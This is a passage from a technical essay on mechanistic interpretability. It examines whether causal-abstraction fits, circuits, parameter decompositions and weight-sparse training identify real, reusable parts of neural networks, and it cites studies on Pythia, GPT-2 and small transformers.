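A small addition to the example shows the difficulty. A rival investigator proposes that the network multiplies first, finding $p = ac$ and $q = bc$, and then adds them. With two hidden units, no map can rescue this hypothesis. The inputs $(1, 2, 4)$ and $(2, 1, 4)$ produce identical hidden states, although $ac$ is 4 for one and 8 for the other. Now give the layer a third unit, $h_3 = a$, with no connection to the output. The network computes exactly what it did before, but its hidden state now determines all three inputs, so the rival can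 describe it by the coordinates

$$p = ac, \qquad q = bc, \qquad c.$$

Copying $p$ from the source run changes it from 4 to 15, while $q$ stays at 8 and $c$ at 4. To turn these coordinates back into activations, the map sets $a$ to $15/4$. The network then outputs $(3.75 + 2) \times 4 = 23$, which equals the $15 + 8$ that the rival algorithm predicts. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. But only the alignment map multiplies $a$ by $c$, and it undoes the multiplication afterwards.

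Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It applies to any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

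The two-unit network above fails the second assumption, so the rival algorithm could not fit it. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy this assumption, if one ignores rounding. The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. Finding the map could require complete knowledge of the network, and a map that works on known inputs may fail on others.

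They therefore tried to learn such maps from data. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and reports whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With linear maps, the variables for these equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, a pattern Geiger and colleagues had also reported. With a non-linear map, itself a ten-layer neural network, the difference between layers disappeared. An investigator using the non-linear map would have lost the evidence about where the network makes each comparison.

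The non-linear map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50. It could not fit one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy on that algorithm stayed near 50 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. In practice, a flexible map does not fit every algorithm, but a failure may be due more to the map than to the network.

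For the indirect-object task, the hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names and so determines which one to output. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps fitted it perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though those models cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

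In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance. Restricting the maps to linear ones makes a high score much harder to obtain from a network that has not learned the behaviour. In the three-unit example, the restriction excludes the rival completely. After any linear swap, the output is a product of two linear expressions in the six input numbers, and the rival's prediction, $a'c' + bc$ (with primes for the source), cannot be written as such a product.

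The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and a test that relies on this assumption cannot also establish it. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, DAS may miss it. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify treating the linear maps' behaviour during training as evidence for linear storage, though they find it tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

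Testing on new material is another safeguard. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the non-linear maps for the indirect-object task scored poorly because they had fitted the algorithm to particular names. A reusable module would require a variable that works for any name.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an illusion that can arise when researchers copy activity along a single direction. Their simplest case is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input unchanged:

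$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if something activated it. Copying $h_3$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output to 5, as expected.

Copying along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ has the same effect. These units are 1 and 0 in the base run, and 5 and 0 in the source run. The swap changes only the component along the diagonal, which adds 2 to each unit and gives 3 and 2. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap uses variation in the disconnected unit $h_1$ to activate the dormant unit $h_2$, so a researcher could conclude that this direction carries $x$ to the output, even though it has no effect in ordinary runs.

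Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal about which position to avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in that MLP and in the residual stream. They copied activity between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, which should make the model favour the wrong name.

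| Activity copied | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Removing the part of each direction that cannot influence later computation preserves most of the effect of the residual stream direction but eliminates most of the effect of the MLP direction. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output.

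Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, part of the direction for $h_3$ is disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part and repeating the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By the same standard, $h_3$ would be an illusion, even though it obviously carries the signal.

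They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Changing only 4.2 per cent of answers suggests to them a failure to find the variable, since successful uses of DAS often score far higher. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that several components may share a signal, in which case one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

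The objection to the test is sound, but it does not affect the result in the first row of the table. Copying the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while copying one direction within it had a large effect the other way. Either the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, or the swap created a signal. Both are possible in principle. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a transformer the corresponding rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, so their case depends on treating the MLP as a separate part. If we accept that boundary, the direction can be used to control the model but is a poor candidate for a step in its normal mechanism.

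### Different circuits for one copying task

Where-then-what has a version of this problem too, since researchers can still find different circuits when both the parts and the task are fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C", they should produce "D". The researchers drew the tokens from one of four bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections between heads and MLP blocks and removes those with the least effect.

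Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many different circuits can represent one mechanism, probably because the model has redundant routes and the search for a circuit keeps only some of them. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that did the same job.

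To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and their methods found differences in both the circuits and their behaviour. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, but that result covers only connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. Two mechanisms could still differ in the features they use inside those components.

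Counting circuits therefore overstates the number of mechanisms. Some of the 85 circuits for XOR may be different ways of marking out the same computation. But showing that two circuits are interchangeable does not show which algorithm they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied partly on interchange interventions, and in the XOR networks several algorithms passed that kind of test perfectly.

The scoring method also affects how circuits compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from each selected component, instead of only the connections the search had chosen, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scoring circuits this way hides the differences between them because it restores most of what the search removed.

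Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar dependence when comparing a dense transformer with one in which three-quarters of the weights were zero. Both predicted the next step in short logical proofs. The two networks' ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far less when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. A rule that always prefers lower-numbered heads, for instance, can make two networks look alike merely because their heads have the same numbers. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

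Their study also tested something close to assembling modules. Some proofs needed only one rule, such as combining $p$ and $q$ into "$p$ and $q$", while others needed two. Circuits for the two-rule proofs included components that belonged to neither single-rule circuit. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on two-rule proofs but had little effect on one-rule proofs. Joining the two single-rule circuits would therefore have left out a necessary part of the mechanism.

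### Stricter criteria, more tests or a lower standard

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose among several explanations. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they consider one fewer neuron a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They prefer a requirement from causal abstraction that researchers account for the whole network and give a causal reason for anything their explanation omits. This would count against a circuit that works alone but omits a second route in the intact network. The requirement would not exclude the rival algorithm for $(a+b)c$, which accounts for every hidden unit if non-linear maps are allowed.

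Stability is another possible criterion. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete random examples from a dataset, search for a circuit each time, and record how often each component appears. They accept a component if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, reject it if it is absent equally often, and otherwise leave it undecided. If each example has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion, the accepted and rejected components will stay the same after any

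$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. Deleting 90 per cent of the examples each time and requiring agreement in 95 per cent of runs, for example, protects against five changes.

On language tasks including the indirect-object task, these circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The method handles accidental features of the dataset well. But the guarantee applies to one search algorithm and one list of components, so two algorithms could produce different stable circuits.

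*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence and deriving predictions that distinguish between a part's possible roles. In its example from neuroscience, mice must remember a planned movement during a short delay, and both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Together, the two experiments suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

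This approach looks more promising than a search for one perfect score, because incompatible explanations seldom predict the same result for every experiment. The two labels for the XOR neuron gave different predictions for an artificial combination of activations, and the non-linear maps for the indirect-object task failed on new names. Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same across conditions, which may be an arrangement of roles rather than a set of components. In the copying circuits, for example, the individual connections varied but the behaviour stayed the same.

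Researchers can also accept any explanation that predicts or controls the network, even if it isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues think this resolves much of the dispute over subspaces, since a direction that activates a dormant route still gives an experimenter control. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change one behaviour, but reusing a module requires more. In the network for $(a+b)c$, a later linear stage could read $a + b$ from the hidden layer and use it for something else. It could not read $ac$, even though the rival explanation predicts every interchange intervention correctly. If an investigator added "computes $ac$" to a library of modules, the module would therefore fail the first time someone tried to use it.

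### From XOR to language models

A circuit can easily pass an XOR test by accident, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and an intermediate variable has few possible patterns across them. A language task can involve thousands of combinations of names and sentences, so a wrong explanation has many more chances to fail. Networks trained on several tasks also seem to allow fewer alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to about four gates.

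Larger networks, however, have more places where an explanation could be located. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. This shows that the problem can occur inside a larger network. But those final layers are about as small as the XOR network, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in the larger layers.

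Researchers have found misleading linear directions in GPT-2 and different circuits for the same task in language models with over a billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The perfect fits to untrained Pythia models required non-linear maps and names that were already in the maps' training data. None of these experiments shows two different algorithms fitting one trained language model equally well under a linear map when tested on unfamiliar inputs. Such a pair could exist undiscovered, because nobody can enumerate the candidates in a model that size.

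## Can the parts be found in the weights, or trained into the network?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, which are the results of a computation, and can contain structure that the network lacks. The computation itself depends on the weights, so some researchers have tried to divide the weights into parts instead. Others have changed how they train the network so that its ordinary neurons and connections make better parts.

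### Criteria for dividing the weights

A network's weights can be written as one long vector, $\theta$. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and its non-zero entries can span several neurons, heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but together they form a single vector. Setting this vector to zero should leave the output unchanged on inputs unrelated to the sky.

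There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, and most of them reveal nothing about how the network works. Listing the weights neuron by neuron is one exact division, but it is long and its parts are polysemantic. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for the division that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. In the version of the method by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, components have to meet four criteria:

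- They sum to the network's weights, $\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$.
- On any one input, the network needs only a few of them.
- The experimenter can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple, with as little computational machinery as possible.

If components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one component and meet the other criteria. Braun and colleagues call components "faithful" if they sum to the network's weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behavior, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

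Requiring removal in any combination rules out many invented parts. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and it only ever receives three inputs: (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.71, 0.71) for "blue square". The natural division has one component for each coordinate:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

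"Blue square" needs both components. A rival division adds a special component for it,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

along with another of the opposite sign to keep the total right. The special component passes on "blue square" by itself, so every input now needs only one component, and the rival seems more economical. But when the input is "blue", an experimenter who removes the cancelling component and leaves the special one in place gets (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). The rival therefore fails. An SAE has no such safeguard, because it never has to give the right answer with an inactive latent switched on.

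The same requirement should allow researchers to add up explanations of single inputs. If the components in $S_1$ are enough for input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ are enough for $x_2$, then keeping both sets should still give the right output for $x_1$:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1}\theta_i\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Some of Mondorf and colleagues' string-editing circuits lost abilities when joined. Parameter decomposition makes this kind of failure part of the training loss.

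### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was as large as the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the output. It then kept the $k$ components with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. Another penalty favoured components of low rank, which read and write along few directions.

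They tested it on three small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, and it recovered the expected components with only small errors. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, it found one component per feature. In the network that had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found components for the individual functions. This second result is weaker evidence if Bhagat and colleagues are right that the network's apparent success came from its training target.

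The method was impractical for anything larger. A hundred components took up a hundred times the network's memory, the investigator had to guess $k$ in advance, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. Gradient estimates are also often a poor guide to what an ablation would do. Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, each belonging to a single weight matrix:

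$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. A component that spans several matrices has to be assembled from subcomponents afterwards.

They also stopped using gradients to decide which parts an input needs. Small trained networks instead predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, from 0 for removable to 1 for indispensable. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

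$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays whole, one with $g = 0.4$ keeps at least 40 per cent of its strength, and one with $g = 0$ may keep any amount or none. The output has to stay close to the original whichever random numbers come up, while a penalty on $g$ favours declaring as many subcomponents as possible removable. The investigator no longer has to choose $k$.

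Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted this method to transformers. They trained a two-layer network with one attention head per layer to do only induction. Five of its six query, key and value matrices each reduced to a single subcomponent, active mainly where the two-step mechanism uses it. The second layer's value matrix used eleven, about five at a time, probably because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens to predict and one direction cannot do this reliably. The decomposed network's outputs almost exactly matched the original's, but its first-layer attention pattern did not. The differences may lie at positions that don't affect the answer, but they show that a decomposition can match a network's outputs without matching its internals.

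Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP lowered the probability of the right sport for one athlete but had little effect for the other. Most of the weights go unused with so little text, and Christensen and Smith warn that training may write a new computation into those weights instead of describing the old one. They changed the training loss to discourage this.

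The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, addressed two main problems. One was that random removals seldom include the most damaging combination, so a decomposition can do well on average and still have serious faults. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an optimiser that searches for the combination of removals that harms the output most, and trained the subcomponents to withstand it.

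The other repair deals with polysemanticity, which can affect weights as well as neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some rank-one subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the activation along $v_c$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The earlier penalty gave no reason to separate the jobs, because two specialised subcomponents cost as much as one that is needed twice as often. They added a penalty that, for a subcomponent needed at $s$ positions in a batch, is roughly

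$$s \log_2(1+s).$$

The training penalty is about 25.4 for one subcomponent needed at eight positions, but about 18.6 in total for two subcomponents needed at four positions each. It therefore favors splitting the jobs between two subcomponents.

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still live at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of these live subcomponents at each token position, or about 2 per cent.

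They then varied the number of subcomponents available, from half to four times as many as in the main run. The number of live subcomponents, now counted as those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that parameter decomposition doesn't keep dividing parts just because there is room for more.

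A second test of splitting is harder to interpret. In the smaller of two transcoders, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the larger one. In the smallest parameter decomposition, 2.7 per cent of subcomponents had more than one close match in the largest. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and subcomponents from separate runs tend not to resemble each other closely.

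Bushnaq and colleagues found that the subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, after excluding very low causal importances. They measured this by giving a language model several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and asking it to find the odd one out.

### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which transcoders leave out. The model has six heads in each layer, and every query and key subcomponent in its second layer spans more than one head. This is a problem for a library of modules in which each head is a unit, as in most of the published circuits.

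The previous-token head, half of the induction mechanism, is an example. One head in the second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the token just before, so a conventional analysis would label it a previous-token head. To find out what produces this attention, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote the score between two positions in head $h$ as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

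$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\big(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_\tau\, u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream at the attending position, $x_{t'}$ is the stream at the earlier position, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between them. The outer factors depend on the text, but the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so it predicts how far back a given pair will tend to attend.

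Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and are needed at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions, respectively. Their middle factor is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in the previous-token head and in several others. Ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Removing only the pair's contribution to the scores also destroyed this attention.

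The heads share a way of selecting which tokens to attend to, but they probably don't all move the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads read from the residual stream and found that most pairs overlapped about as much as random matrices would. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that different heads bring forward different information about recent tokens.

Query subcomponent 316 also combines with key subcomponent 119, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct the attention of several heads to the last boundary in the text. The supposed previous-token head takes part in both behaviours, so ablating it would remove only some of the model's attention to recent tokens, along with some of its attention to boundaries. An investigator could easily conclude that the previous-token module is less important than it is, or that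 it has a second function.

Other pairs are more selective. Query subcomponent 308 responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only if "it" or "there" came earlier. Paired with a key subcomponent that responds to "it", it detects phrases such as "it is". The pair can also mistakenly link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The label "detects impersonal phrases" would leave out this mistake, which someone predicting the model's behaviour would want to know about.

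### How much of the model the pieces explain

The decomposed model loses much of the original's ability when only the needed subcomponents are kept. Bushnaq and colleagues report its loss on new text and the share of pretraining compute it recovers. A share of 27 per cent means that the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did after 27 per cent of its training.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
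|---|---|---|
| None replaced (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The needed ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Few studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent. By that standard, 8 to 27 per cent for a whole model is respectable, though GPT-4 is so much larger that the comparison cannot rank the methods. Recovering only 8 to 27 per cent does mean that the pieces leave out much of what the small model learned late in training.

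The claim that the remaining subcomponents can be removed in any combination also fails when the most harmful combination is searched for. After 20 search steps, the divergence between the decomposed and original models' predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, so removing some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents ruins the output.

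Complete resistance to such a search may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a network has 100 inactive circuits in superposition, each adding interference of 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in either direction, which does little harm. An adversary who removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 0.5, which could change the output even though the list of circuits is correct. To limit the problem, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary in these tests use the same removals for every text in a batch. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations that researchers would realistically perform, but they don't know how much robustness that would take.

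Decompositions with different random seeds agree only moderately. Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another, and averaged the similarities. The result was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. This lower figure is partly a matter of arithmetic, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions:

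$$\cos(uv^{\top},\, u'v'^{\top}) = \cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output scored 0.81. Those trained on the model's final output, as the subcomponents are, scored 0.44, so some of the disagreement may come from the training target. Still, a library entry for query subcomponent 316 would have to describe its role, for example as "draws attention to recent tokens in most heads", because the number 316 identifies it only in one run on one model.

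### Using activations to choose among divisions of the weights

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) that the weights alone don't determine how to divide them, because a matrix can be divided in many ways and nothing in it shows which division the model uses on real text. Their method learns a sparse dictionary for the residual stream and a set of rank-one weight components at the same time. Each component is switched on only when its own dictionary entry is active, and the active components must together reproduce their matrix's output.

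They tested single matrices from three models, using the same kind of odd-one-out task, in which guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded components | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial decomposition, also trained on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The adversarial method therefore performed close to chance on the two larger models. Its components also worked poorly for editing. In Qwen3 8B, removing the activation-grounded components that most affected a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while for adversarial components the ratio was 0.9. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, and they decomposed a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the layers together. Even so, the tests are a reason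 to doubt that the small model's results will carry over to larger ones without changes.

To get these scores, Cao and colleagues drop two major requirements, that the components sum to the weights and that the inactive ones be removable in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects. The training loss therefore no longer penalises a "blue square" component, so it is unclear whether the method avoids the splitting that affects SAEs. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method.

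Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the heads of the indirect-object circuit. In one induction head they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names, and removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Components in a duplicate-token head and an induction head fed into an S-inhibition head, in the order that Wang and colleagues had described. This adds detail to a known mechanism, but Cao and colleagues already knew which heads to examine and what to expect. The components were also too coarse for the explanation. One represents "a token after a name", but the circuit must record which name the token followed.

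### Networks trained to have fewer connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to have simple parts, instead of searching for such parts in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they held nearly all the weights at zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned these networks to find the smallest circuit for each of a set of simple tasks, most of which involved predicting the next token of computer code.

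At a similar pretraining loss, the circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers. One circuit closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In an early MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Each step is an activity that a reader can check against a handful of weights, so this circuit comes closer than most to what Darden requires of a mechanism.

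For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Such a network isn't competitive on performance, so its main use is as a model organism, a simple system that researchers study in the hope that its mechanisms also occur in more complicated ones.

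To test that hope, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse network and a dense one at each layer. An experimenter can change an interpretable part of the sparse network, translate the change, and see whether the dense network responds as expected. They describe the results as preliminary. A successful translation would show that the part corresponds to something that can control the dense network, but the bridge is also trained and might supply some of that correspondence itself.

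### Are these better modules?

Modules are easier to recognise in a weight-sparse network because each neuron has few connections to follow. Subcomponents in an ordinary network still have to be labelled from the texts where they matter, but their fixed interactions provide a check on the labels. For example, the distance effect of the pair 316 and 329 is visible in the weights before anyone looks at a text.

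The evidence on recurrence is mixed. Query subcomponent 316 works with different partners in two behaviours, but it is too widely active to narrow down a hypothesis much. The same is true of the heads that all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Across random seeds, individual subcomponents recur less reliably than ordinary transcoder latents. For weight-sparse networks, the important question is whether their modules recur in dense networks, and the bridges between the two are only a first step towards answering it.

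Parameter decomposition does better on stable activity. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs in three ways: one at a time, all together with each receiving the original activations, and all together with errors passing from layer to layer. The decomposition raised the loss by about 0.3 to 0.4 in each case. Transcoders trained on final outputs with the original activations raised it by as little as 0.18 under those conditions but by about 3 when errors could accumulate, so they had learned to work in one setting. This test changes only the parts' surroundings, though, and a module also has to keep its role on unfamiliar text.

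Neither approach yet makes it possible to predict how parts will behave together. The removal criterion is meant to address this, but it covers only which parts an experimenter can remove, not how two needed parts will interact at a nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them. Weight-sparse networks make such functions easier to read, but Sheng and Fu's sparse network still needed extra components for proofs that combined two rules.

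### Does simplicity find parts or define them?

Every decomposition depends partly on the method, which allows only rank-one subcomponents. In the small induction network, this constraint split the single job of carrying a token's identity into eleven pieces. To recover that job as one part, researchers have to group the pieces, and the grouping depends on another definition of simplicity.

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by minimising the length of a description. A setting called $\alpha$ determines how heavily this length counts the size of each group. For two subcomponents that the model needs equally often, merging them shortens the description approximately when

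$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model needs one when it needs the other, and $k$ is the number of groups. With 1,024 groups and $q = 0.5$, the threshold is 5. An investigator who sets $\alpha$ to 4 will find one module, and an investigator who sets it to 6 will find two, in the same network with the same data. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune this setting carefully and rarely used the groups. They also say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and no reason to think that their present substitutes are the best ones.

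But investigators can choose a criterion without controlling whether anything meets it. A biologist who tests for reverse transcriptase decides what counts as the enzyme, and the test can still come out negative. Similarly, no term in the training loss refers to the previous token or to spreading attention over several heads. The method didn't fix the number of live subcomponents either, and that number stayed roughly constant even though the method could have used the extra capacity.

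Correct predictions about things the criterion doesn't measure are better evidence that a part is real than a low score on the criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues tested one such prediction by taking a subcomponent that predicts emoticons and changing its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model became more likely to write "o" where the subcomponent had predicted emoticons, with some side effects elsewhere. They picked the example because it looked promising, and conventional fine-tuning still did better. A more demanding test would select subcomponents at random and record the predicted effect of each edit beforehand.

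Weight-sparse training applies the preference for simplicity to the network instead of to its description. The neurons and connections in Gao and colleagues' circuits are certainly parts of the networks they trained. But a dense network may not close quotations in the same way, because a network with few connections may have to use a mechanism that a network with many would not.

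## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

Every method of finding parts in a network relies on assumptions about what parts are like, for instance that they are rarely active, have low rank or have few connections. Biologists make similar assumptions about living things, and philosophers of science disagree about whether the right divisions depend on nature or on the investigator's purpose. This disagreement matters for modular subassembly because researchers can share a library of modules only if they divide networks in compatible ways.

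### Reasons to expect natural parts

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems tend to have natural parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. In a building, for example, heat spreads quickly within a room but slowly through the walls. Someone predicting a room's temperature over the next minute can ignore the other rooms, while someone predicting it over the next day needs to know only the average temperature of each of the others.

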